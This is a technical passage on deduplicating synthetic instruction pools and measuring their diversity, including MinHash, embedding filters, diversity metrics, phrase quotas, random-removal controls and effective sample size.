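Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, built a MinHash index for much larger collections. It stores the bands from each batch as sorted files on disk, which a program can search without loading them into memory. With 16 bands, the index needs 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6,500 for an ordinary in-memory index. It processed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the signatures. It doesn't merge chains of matching documents into single groups, because common boilerplate text would make some groups enormous.

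Each file also records which batch it came from, so the developer can withdraw a bad batch. To make this possible, the index keeps the bands of documents deleted for matching an earlier batch. A new document can therefore be deleted because it resembles one that is no longer in the collection. Recording the batch would be useful for instruction pools too, for example if one prompt turns out to have produced faulty tasks.

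### Alternatives to keeping one copy

Developers of pretraining data have tried keeping more than one copy from each group of duplicates, or changing how often the model trains on each copy. They tested these methods on web pages and code, so the results may not apply to instructions.

#### Keeping part of each group

*UltraData-Code* keeps half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, rounding up. This removed 45% of the Python files, so at least 91% of all the Python files belonged to such a group. Keeping one file per group could have removed up to twice as many. The paper's main experiments compare later stages of processing, so they don't show whether keeping half is better than keeping one.

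Keeping half of a group of slot variants is probably too many, since a group of 500 would still have 250. The table compares this rule with keeping at most three, as in *CUA-Gym*, and with keeping the square root of the group's size. Roy Dipta and colleagues used square roots to decide how many claims to take from each source, and the same rule could work for groups of similar instructions.

| Group size | Keep one | Keep half | Square root | Limit of three |
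|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 250 | 22 | 3 |

#### Deleting only after several matches

*CuraWeb*'s penalty system has an effect similar to a limit on group size. Each match adds points to a page's total, from 2 for a cosine of 0.90 to 8 for 0.99 or more. The filter deletes the page when its total reaches 10.

Suppose 500 instructions all have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with one another, and the filter takes them one at a time. Each instruction it keeps adds 3 points to each of the remaining ones, so it keeps four and deletes the other 496. At a cosine of 0.99, it would keep two. In an isolated pair with a cosine of 0.99, the second instruction gets only 8 points, too few to delete it, so the developer needs exact matching or a separate strict threshold to remove obvious copies.

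The penalties roughly halved the share of false matches among pairs with cosines between 0.90 and 0.92, to 44%, and lowered it to 28% among pairs above 0.99. These rates are still high, so having a model judge the flagged pairs would be safer if the pool is small enough to make that practical.

#### Training less often on common text

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing and instead have the model train less often on common text. They first train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. A text's commonness *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. They then sort the texts by commonness, divide them into 20 segments and give each segment a sampling weight of

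*W* = *C*(1/*p*)^*T*,

where *p* is the commonness at the segment's boundary, *C* makes the weights add up to 1 and *T* sets how strongly commonness counts. In their main experiments, the largest weight was ten times the smallest.

Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text, scored an average of 36.8% on 12 tasks with no further deduplication, 37.4% with MinHash and 38.6% with the weights. The MinHash version came from a separate dataset that had also gone through extra cleaning, so the comparison isn't exact. The weights also helped on two datasets that other developers had already deduplicated thoroughly.

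This method works less well for generated instructions, because it measures how predictable the wording is rather than whether a similar instruction exists. A unique request in plain language could get a low weight, while an oddly worded paraphrase such as (4) could get a high one. The developer would also have to pay for a response to every duplicate.

#### Training more often on repeated text

FineWeb2 bases the number of times each page is repeated in training on the share of pages its quality filters removed from duplicate groups of the same size. Pages from the group size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times, and those from group sizes with above-average removal rates appear once. In French, pages with no duplicates and pages with the most duplicates both tended to be lower in quality than those in between. Repeating pages this way generally improved the trained models.

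There is less reason to do this with generated instructions. Several websites may copy a page because people found it useful, but 267 copies of the same request from a model mostly reflect the model's habits.

#### Choosing a representative subset

If the developer knows how many instructions they want, they can choose a representative subset instead of setting a threshold. Roy Dipta and colleagues did this to cut about 17,000 claims to 5,000. They looked for a subset *S* with a high value of

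*f*(*S*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈*S* *s*(*i*, *j*),

where *s* is the similarity between two claims and the sum covers the whole pool. The value is high when every claim has a close match in the subset. The program adds one claim at a time, always the one that raises the total most.

With ROUGE-L as the measure, choosing three of the six samples this way gives (1), then (5), then (4). The greedy filter kept the same three at a threshold of 0.7, so this method doesn't correct the measure's mistakes. Roy Dipta and colleagues found that replacing this method with random selection lowered accuracy, especially on tests unlike the training data. Their experiment is closer to instruction tuning than the web experiments are, but it used a fact-checking model and a pool that had already been deduplicated.

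## Checking for repetition across the whole pool

A pairwise filter guarantees only that no two of the instructions it keeps are too similar. It doesn't limit how many of them share an opening, a topic or a sentence pattern. These four instructions all begin with "Write a" and involve a lighthouse:

- A: "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter."
- B: "Write a poem in which an old lighthouse speaks to the sea."
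- C: "Write a diary entry by a sailor who sees a lighthouse."
- D: "Write a speech for the reopening of a village lighthouse."

Their ROUGE-L scores are all well below the usual threshold of 0.7:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| **B** | | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| **C** | | | 0.38 |

Two 12-word instructions that share only "Write a" score 0.17 for lexical overlap. MinHash wouldn't match them either, because they have no three-word shingle in common. A filter could accept a thousand more such instructions if the rest of the wording varied enough.

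Responses can be repetitive even when the instructions are varied, and a filter that compares only instructions can't detect this. Finding repetition in either the instructions or the responses requires counting across the whole pool.

### Opening words

The simplest check is to count how many instructions begin with the same few words. Of the six sample instructions, three begin with "write a", two with "list three" and one with "compose a". A developer can compare these shares with those in a human-written set of the same type.

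The same count works for responses. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 writing tasks, usually ten times each. For each task, they found the share of answers that began with the most common five words. Even if all *N* answers begin differently, this share is 1/*N*, so they corrected for it:

*T* = 100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*),

where *p* is the average share over all tasks. If six out of ten answers begin the same way, *T* is 56.

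Scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large. With ten answers per task, these correspond to average shares of about 32% and 92%. Some of the repetition was appropriate, since many emails greeted a recipient named in the task. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by only 1.2 to 8.7 points.

These figures describe repeated answers to the same task, so they don't predict how often answers to different instructions will begin alike. They matter most to developers who collect several responses per instruction.

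Measuring vocabulary instead can be misleading. Roongta and colleagues found that every model, including Mistral Large, used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts the researchers chose for comparison.

### Verb and noun pairs

An instruction's main verb and its object show the task more clearly than its opening words. *Self-Instruct* used a parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, to find the main verb and its first direct object. Samples (1), (2) and (3) give "write story", (4) gives "compose tale", and (5) and (6) give "list reasons".

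Only 26,559 of the 52,445 generated instructions (51%) contained such a verb and noun pair. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, form 80 pairs. These accounted for about 7,300 instructions, which is 14% of the pool and 28% of the instructions with a pair. So no small set of pairs dominates the pool, although these 80 cover a substantial part of it.

This is limited evidence of variety, because the count leaves out almost half the pool. Many of the missing instructions are questions or have more complex clauses, such as "Classify whether the user is satisfied with the service." Thousands of instructions could begin with "Classify whether" without affecting the 14%. The figure also leaves out the less common objects of the 20 verbs, so it understates how often those verbs appear.

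Verb and noun pairs also don't show what an instruction is about. The four lighthouse instructions give four different pairs, so they would look varied under this check. *Self-Instruct* didn't report the same count for human-written instructions, so it is hard to judge whether 14% is high.

### Stock phrases in responses

To find stock phrases, a developer can count how often each word or short phrase appears in the responses and divide by its frequency in human text:

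*ρ* = *f*(model) / *f*(human)

For example, a phrase that appears 60 times in 2 million words of responses has a frequency of 30 per million. If its frequency in human text is 0.5 per million, *ρ* is 60.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, calculated this ratio for 2,000 pieces of creative writing that Gemma 3 12B generated from Reddit prompts. After removing function words, they found that "heart hammered ribs" appeared 1,192 times as often as in human text, and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times.

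Less specific prompts can produce even more repetition. Hamilton and Mimno (*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times, using five short prompts such as "Write a story." At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. The table compares how often some of these words appear in the stories and in 2,700 published novels.

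| Word | Generated stories (per million words) | Novels (per million words) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 546 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 899 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 208 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 8 |

Hamilton and Mimno traced the habit to 3,053 stories in the training data of one model, OLMo 3. These made up less than 4% of the stories used to tune the model and were spread over many topics, so deleting near-duplicates would probably have left most of them in place. Hamilton and Mimno didn't train a model without them, so it isn't certain that the stories caused the habit.

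Stock phrases also occur outside fiction. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of model-written text, reports that "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the English collection and that it occurred in output from several companies' models.

The ratio is unreliable for words that are rare in human text, because a small change in their human frequency can change it a lot. It makes sense to set a minimum count and also check their frequency in the responses. The human text should match the responses in genre and period. Roongta and colleagues found far more em dashes in model output than in older emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, but note that typographic differences may explain part of the gap.

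A fixed list of suspicious phrases soon goes out of date. In the same tests, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. A developer should therefore build the list from the pool being checked.

### Sentence patterns

Texts can repeat a grammatical pattern without repeating any phrase. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for such patterns in four steps:

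1. Label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective.
2. Count every run of *n* labels, for example six in a row.
3. Treat the 100 most common runs as patterns.
4. Divide the number of texts that contain at least one pattern by the total number of texts.

For instance, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of labels but share only the word "a". Samples (1), (2) and (3) also have identical sequences.

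In summaries of film reviews, on average, 95% of model outputs contained a six-label pattern, compared with 38% of human texts. Length explains some of this difference, because longer texts have more chances to contain a pattern. People used 0.040 patterns per word, and three of the nine models used only slightly more, between 0.041 and 0.043. The evidence from news summaries is stronger, because people used 0.013 patterns per word and the models used 0.024 to 0.042. All of these models are now old.

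Repetition is normal in some genres. Among summaries of medical evidence, 83% of the human texts contained a pattern, compared with an average of 88% of the model outputs.

Repeated sentence patterns do the most harm when each subject has its own pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of OLMo 2 on facts, using a single sentence pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40–51% when the prompt used a pattern from another type. A real pool would rarely be this extreme. A developer can check for the problem by counting patterns within each subject.

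### Topic shares

To measure topics, a developer can group the instruction embeddings with k-means, read a few examples from each cluster to name it, and calculate its share of the pool. The shares can then be combined into an effective number of topics,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*. Four equal topics give 4. If one topic has 70% of the instructions and three others have 10% each, the result is about 2.6.

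The effective number can hide a dominant topic, so the largest topic's share should be reported with it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time, and the effective number was 6.23 even though most answers mentioned a river. Some models gave several metaphors in one answer, which raised the figure. Among answers with a single metaphor, it was only 1.86.

The number of clusters also depends partly on the method and settings a developer chooses. On the same sets of answers, three clustering methods found anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters, depending on the topic and settings. To compare two pools, a developer should cluster them together with the same settings.

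### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of distinct items without dividing them into topics. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, describe the calculation, which has three steps:

1. Make a table of the similarity between every pair of instructions, with 1 for each instruction compared with itself, and divide every entry by the number of instructions.
2. Find the table's eigenvalues, numbers *λ*ᵢ that add up to 1 and measure how the pool spreads over independent directions.
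3. Compute exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ), the same formula as for topics.

Two instructions with a similarity of 0 have a score of 2, and two identical ones have a score of 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

For a large pool, even moderate similarity lowers the score a great deal. Here are the results for 1,000 instructions if every pair has the same similarity:

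| Similarity of every pair | Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 690 |
| 0.3 | 231 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 15 |

A cosine threshold of 0.8 would remove no instructions from any of the four pools. Some encoders give high similarity scores even to unrelated texts, which would make a varied pool look repetitive. The Vendi Score is therefore most useful for comparing pools of the same size with the same encoder, ideally including a human-written pool.

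### Testing the measures on a pool with swapped instructions

Ba and colleagues tested whether several measures could detect a gradual loss of variety. They took 400 instructions from Dolly-15K, a human-written dataset, and replaced up to 75% of them with close neighbours of the remaining ones. Each replacement came from the same task category, so the size of the set and the mix of categories stayed roughly constant. They repeated the experiment ten times with different samples.

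The replacements had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the instructions they were chosen to resemble, compared with 0.11 for random pairs in the same category. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep most of them, although the paper calls them near-duplicates.

Ba and colleagues' own measure, PLDiv, links all the instructions into a tree with the smallest total distance, then adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides by four. Three instructions joined by links of 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.265. If a closer instruction replaces the most distant one, shortening the 0.9 link to 0.1, the score falls to 0.065.

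| Share replaced | Average PLDiv |
|---|---|
| 0% | 115.5 |
| 10% | 112.2 |
| 25% | 107.9 |
| 50% | 99.7 |
| 75% | 92.7 |

PLDiv fell at every step and tracked the share of original instructions more closely than the Vendi Score or the lexical measures did. But replacing three-quarters of the set lowered PLDiv by only 20%, and a value such as 99.7 is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. The test also favours embedding-based measures over lexical ones, because the researchers chose the replacements by embedding similarity.

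PLDiv ignores exact copies, because a copy adds a link of length zero. A developer should count those separately.

### Reducing the repetition

Lowering the pairwise threshold mostly doesn't help. A ROUGE-L filter would need a threshold of 0.26 or lower to reduce the four lighthouse instructions to one. That threshold is below the average of 0.34 that *Self-Instruct* found for ordinary overlap, so the filter would also delete many unrelated instructions. A lower threshold also does nothing about stock phrases in the responses.

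#### Varying the prompts and models

Varying the seeds, personas and subjects in the generation prompt reduces repetition before the filtering stage. Yin and colleagues, for example, got fewer repeated requests when they used personas. Asking the model in general terms to be original is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so an embedding measure alone would have exaggerated the improvement.

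Using several models may also reduce repetition less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. One model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

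Schaeffer and colleagues point out that answers to the same request tend to be similar even when their ideas differ. With the same encoder, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence seems real but smaller than it appears from the raw scores. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

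#### Quotas and running counts

A quota limits the share of the pool that any opening, topic or phrase can take. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 instructions begin with "Write a" and the developer wants to lower this share to 20%. If the developer keeps the other 6,000, only 1,500 of the "Write a" instructions can stay, and many of the 2,500 deleted may be useful. Applying the quota during generation avoids much of this waste.

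Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for character names in stories by 20 models. They measured the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name,

Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *c*ᵢ is the number of characters with name *i* and *N* is the total. If four of ten characters are called Elias and the rest have different names, the probability is 12/90, or 13%.

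Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 most common names lowered the average probability from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but other names became common, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. The share of characters with real first names in English stories also fell, from 52% to 20%.

A running count worked better. The model wrote each story with placeholders and then suggested five sets of names. A program rejected any set containing a name that made up 2% or more of the names in either the model's usual output or the current run, then chose the remaining set that the model rated most likely. This lowered the probability to 0.4% and kept the share of real first names in English at 44%, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. The probability was 1.0% when only first names were compared, so that Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne counted as the same name.

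#### Rewriting

Rewriting can change a common opening without losing the instruction. D could become "Our village lighthouse reopens on Saturday. What should I say in my speech?" This changes the opening and the sentence pattern but not the subject, so a pool with too many instructions about lighthouses would still need a quota on topics. The developer should also check that each new version makes the same request.

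A developer can rewrite only the responses that contain stock phrases, or prevent those phrases during generation. Paech and colleagues built a tool that, when a banned phrase appears, goes back to the start of the phrase, makes its first token less likely and resumes generating. The tool can suppress more than 8,000 phrases, but it reduces generation speed by 69–96%.

They also fine-tuned a model on its corrections, which removed 83–92% of the banned phrases with little loss of writing quality. However, when Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a model tuned this way, it repeated new names in place of the banned ones. A developer who bans phrases should therefore check the new output for any repeated phrases, including ones that weren't on the original list.

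## Testing whether filtering improves the trained model

A less repetitive pool doesn't necessarily produce a better model, because the deleted instructions may have been harmless or even useful as extra training examples. The most direct test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, but the result depends on what the developer keeps the same between them.

### What to hold fixed

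Suppose a developer generates 50,000 instructions with responses, and a filter keeps 30,000 of them. The developer could reasonably train on any of these sets, where a pass means going through the whole set once:

| Training set | Instructions generated | Examples in the set | Passes | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50,000 | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 |
| Filtered | 50,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 |
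| Filtered, trained for longer | 50,000 | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 |
| Filtered, then refilled | 83,000 | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 |
| Randomly reduced | 50,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 |

If each model trains for three passes over its own dataset, the filtered model sees fewer duplicates but also gets 40% less training. If it is worse than the unfiltered model, the shorter training could be the reason. If the two are equally good, filtering has cut training compute by 40%, which may be all the developer wanted to know.

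Five passes over the filtered set give the same number of training steps (adjustments to the model) as three passes over the unfiltered set. But the model then processes each remaining example five times instead of three, so it is more likely to memorise particular responses.

Refilling the filtered set keeps the number of examples and training steps the same, so it tests whether replacing 20,000 near-duplicates with new, distinct instructions improves the model. However, the developer has to generate at least two-thirds more instructions, and even more if a smaller share passes the filter as the pool grows. If generation is the main expense, a fairer comparison is with an unfiltered set of all 83,000 instructions.

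### Random removal as a control

Comparing the filtered set with the randomly reduced one isolates the effect of which examples the filter keeps, because both sets are the same size, cost the same to generate and are used for the same number of training steps. If the filtered set trains a better model, the filter kept better examples than random selection did. If both do as well as the full pool, the pool was larger than it needed to be. Abbas and colleagues included this control when they tested SemDeDup on images.

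Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, tested many ways of building a dataset of mathematics, code and science problems with worked solutions. One experiment shows why the control matters. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, cut the set in half in various ways, and trained a model on each half. These are some of the models' average scores on eight tests:

| Answers used for training | Average score |
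|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 41.6 |
| Half, keeping the shortest answers to each question | 41.1 |
| Half, after a language model removed answers it judged wrong | 40.0 |

Keeping the shortest answers halved the data and lost 0.8 points compared with the full set, but random removal lost only 0.3. Without the random comparison, the filter would have looked successful. In 37 tests of question filters across the three subjects, 19 scored above random choice and 18 below it. These filters judged difficulty or quality rather than duplication, but a deduplication filter also needs to be compared with random removal.

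A filter can also change the mix of subjects. Fan and colleagues' MinHash filter removed 45% of their chemistry questions but only 15% of their physics questions. If a model trained on the result improved at physics, the larger share of physics questions could be the reason. A second control, which randomly removes the same percentage from each subject as the filter did, would rule this out.

Finally, the developer has to allow for chance. Suppose the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of *s*. With *r* runs on each set, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

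*s*√(2/*r*).

If *s* is 1 point, a difference must be about 2.8 points to reach two standard errors with one run per set, 1.6 points with three runs, and 1 point with eight. The developer should draw a new random subset for each control run, since one subset may be unusually good or bad.

### Deduplication with one or several answers per question

Guha and colleagues also ran one of the more careful tests of deduplication, comparing no deduplication, exact matching and a fuzzy filter, each with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. In every run they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, so the filtered sets were as large as the unfiltered ones. With 16 answers per question, a set of that size covers only 1,975 questions.

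The fuzzy filter's similarity score resembles ROUGE-L, but it compares characters instead of words and divides by the length of the longer text:

100 × LCS / max(*m*, *n*)

Samples (1) and (2) score 95, (5) and (6) score 90, and (1) and (3) score 88. A threshold of 93 would delete (2) and keep (6), which no ROUGE-L threshold can do. This is partly luck, because "afraid" and "scared" share three letters in the same order. With a six-letter synonym that shared none, (1) and (2) would score 89, lower than (5) and (6), which are opposite requests. The appendix that defines the score doesn't give a threshold, so it isn't clear how strict the filter was.

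The table gives the average score over all eight tests, whichever subject the training questions came from.

| Training questions | Answers per question | No deduplication | Exact | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 36.0 |
| Science | 1 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Science | 4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
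| Science | 16 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Code | 4 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Code | 16 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 41.2 |

Deduplication made no consistent difference in science or code. In science, both filters lowered the score slightly with one answer per question and raised it slightly with 16.

In mathematics, by contrast, exact matching beat no deduplication at every number of answers, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Mathematics is also the most relevant subject for generated pools, because a language model wrote its questions, while the science questions came from a physics forum and chemistry textbooks.

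There are two reasons for caution. The first is noise. Four of the nine mathematics averages have standard errors above 1 point, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the other averages in the table. The gain also doesn't come consistently from the mathematics tests:

| Answers per question | Mathematics tests, no deduplication | Mathematics tests, exact | Code tests, no deduplication | Code tests, exact |
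|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 13.9 | 11.0 |

With 4 answers per question, the model trained without deduplication did better on mathematics. Its average was lower because it scored very poorly on code, which may have been specific to that run. With 1 and 16 answers, the models trained with deduplication scored much higher on mathematics, but the scores without deduplication had standard errors of almost 4 points.

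The second reason is that the fuzzy filter didn't help. It should delete exact copies too, so if those copies were hurting the model, it should have produced a similar gain. The fuzzy filter may also have deleted useful slot variants, since two 200-character problems that differ in three digits score at least 98 even though their answers may be different. Or much of the gain from exact matching may have been chance. The results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

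Guha and colleagues chose exact matching for mathematics and science and no deduplication for code, with 16 answers per question in all three domains. Exact matching takes so little compute that this choice is sensible even on weak evidence. Other decisions mattered far more. For instance, the best and worst of 27 sources of code questions differed by 17.2 points.

All eight tests cover mathematics, code or science, and most have answers that a program can check. They wouldn't detect whether a model trained on thousands of similar stories had begun to write the same story for everyone.

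### Removing the most similar examples

The Ling Team tested an embedding filter on its own synthetic data. The filter compared responses as well as prompts. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, removing the 10–20% of examples with the highest cosine similarity did not harm the model's core abilities.

The paper gives no scores for this test and doesn't compare the filter with random removal. The missing comparison matters a great deal here, because a large instruction dataset can lose far more than 20% at random with little effect. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, worked with 2 million examples from Ling 2.0, a later version of the data. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the full set and on various subsets of 70,000, or 3.5%. Each score is the average of five runs on four tests of mathematics, knowledge,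 programming and reasoning:

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 2 million examples | 83.25 |
| 70,000 chosen at random | 82.58 |
| 70,000 chosen by length | 74.24 |
| 70,000 chosen by an earlier embedding method | 82.60 |
| 70,000 chosen by the new method | 83.96 |

Randomly removing 96.5% of the data lowered performance by only 0.67 points, so removing 10–20% at random would probably have had no measurable effect. The Ling Team's result therefore doesn't show that the most similar examples were the right ones to remove. It does suggest that a developer with similar data can safely delete them and save some training time.

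#### Selection and deduplication

The 0.71-point lead of Shu and colleagues' new method over the full set doesn't show that deduplication helps, because the method can choose two nearly identical examples. For each example from the target tests in turn, it adds the closest training example it hasn't already chosen, and it repeats this until the set has 70,000 examples.

A deduplication filter removes instructions that are too similar to ones already kept, while targeted selection keeps instructions that are similar enough to the tasks the model will be given. On the six samples, the two can give opposite results. If the target were stories about timid dragons, selection would choose (1), (2) and (4), but a good deduplication filter would keep only one of them.

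The "redundancy" in the paper's title refers to the embeddings. Shu and colleagues found that reducing every number in the training examples' vectors to its sign barely changed which examples were chosen. Their best method therefore rescales the vectors so that a few directions no longer dominate the cosine similarity. Rescaling might also help a deduplication filter, but they didn't test that.

### An older test of an embedding filter

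Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tested a greedy embedding filter more directly. They selected 6,000 examples from each of two pools, fine-tuned LLaMA-1 13B on each set, and had GPT-4 score the model's conversations out of 10 on the MT-Bench test. One pool combined about 300,000 examples from the best instruction datasets of the time. The other had 100,000 examples from simpler datasets, including Stanford Alpaca's generated instructions.

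The filter beat random selection by 0.35 points on the first pool and 0.34 on the second. But the paper's other tables give a different random baseline, and on the second pool the two baselines differ by more than 0.34 points.

| Method | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the full pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Random choice in the diversity test | 5.82 | 4.34 |
| Embedding filter in the diversity test | 6.17 | 4.68 |

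An appendix explains at least part of the difference. For the diversity test, Liu and colleagues first narrowed each pool to examples with near-average complexity and quality scores, so that the methods would differ mainly in diversity. The filter's score of 4.68 should therefore be compared with 4.34, not 4.93. Narrowing the second pool may have excluded its best examples, which would lower both results. Scores may also vary by half a point from one random sample to another, in which case a gain of 0.34 is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report repeated runs that would show whether they do.

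The test also gives the filter a small advantage unrelated to diversity. The filter processes examples in order of their complexity and quality scores, so it is more likely to select the higher-scoring ones even within the narrowed pool. A stricter control would select examples in the same order without the filter.

#### Is the threshold of 0.9 a distance or a similarity?

In the paper's text, the filter keeps an example if its cosine distance to the nearest kept example is above 0.9, but in the pseudo-code it keeps the example if the distance is below 0.9. Taken literally, the rule in the text requires a cosine similarity below 0.1. The filter used vectors from LLaMA-1, which wasn't trained to compare texts, and such models tend to give even unrelated pairs a much higher similarity. The filter could hardly have found 6,000 examples that far apart.

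The pseudo-code makes sense if its "distance" is really a similarity. The filter then keeps an example when its similarity to every kept example is below 0.9, which is an ordinary threshold. This reading also fits what happened when Liu and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. The filter still beat the baseline with LLaMA's vectors but did much worse at some settings with E5-Large-V2's. E5 encoders give most pairs high similarities, so a small change in a similarity threshold can greatly change what the filter keeps.

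The ambiguity matters in practice because Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, the documentation for a version of this filter in the distilabel library, gives 0.9 as the default minimum distance. The code also compares each example with the whole pool instead of only those kept so far, so it deletes both examples when two are too similar. It would delete all 267 identical requests about *Pride and Prejudice* in Yin and colleagues' pool, whereas a greedy filter would keep one. Developers who use the library should at least change the threshold and remove exact copies before filtering.

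### Why the answer may depend on the size of the model

Two instructions with the same meaning may be nearly redundant for a large model but not for a small one. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this using gradients in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. A text's gradient describes how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that text better. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either changes the model in much the same way.

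They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered each in several ways, such as dropping words, capitalising every other letter, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and altered versions. In smaller models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English page's was. In larger models, the altered versions were consistently closer. They didn't test ordinary paraphrases, but the same pattern seems likely for (1) and (4). A small model would learn from them as two separate texts, and a large model would learn from them more as if one text were repeated.

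Close neighbours also become more common as a collection grows. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages with EmbeddingGemma and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose steadily in samples of up to about a million pages, then much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, the faster rise began in a sample about a tenth as large. This was only one synthetic collection, and most instruction pools are far smaller, but the result agrees with other evidence that model-generated text becomes repetitive sooner than web text.

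#### Effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues combine these ideas in a formula for how many independent examples a repetitive set is worth. Let *n* be the number of examples, *K* the number of distinct meanings, and *ρ* the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples with the same meaning, after subtracting the average gradient of all examples. The formula follows in four steps:

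1. Each example's gradient varies around the average with variance *σ*². If all *n* were independent, the variance of their mean would be *σ*²/*n*.
2. If all meanings are equally common, two examples have the same meaning with probability 1/*K*. Such a pair has covariance *ρσ*², and other pairs have none.
3. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the mean becomes (*σ*²/*n*)(1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*).
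4. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give the same variance:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*)

Suppose a pool of 50,000 instructions contains 10,000 distinct meanings. With *ρ* = 0.2, the denominator is about 2, so the pool is equivalent to about 25,000 independent examples. That number falls to about 10,000 with *ρ* = 0.8, because the denominator rises to about 5.

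Under the formula, a perfect filter that keeps one instruction per meaning would leave 10,000 independent instructions, whatever the value of *ρ*.

| *ρ* | Effective size of all 50,000 | Effective size after perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 14,300 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For a large model with *ρ* = 0.8, deleting 40,000 instructions would not reduce the effective sample and would cut the compute for each pass by 80%. For a small model with *ρ* = 0.2, the same filter would discard 60% of the effective sample. A test on a small model could therefore make deduplication look worse than it would be for a large one.

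The formula is less convincing when one meaning is much more common than the others. *K* then becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The four versions of the *Pride and Prejudice* request made up 744 of 10,000 instructions. If all the others were unique, *K* would be about 178, and with *ρ* = 0.8 the effective sample size would be about 220. That can't be a good measure of the pool's value, since the pool still contains 9,256 different requests. The formula measures how much the average gradient varies, which one large group can dominate, so it is more useful when repetition is spread evenly across a pool.

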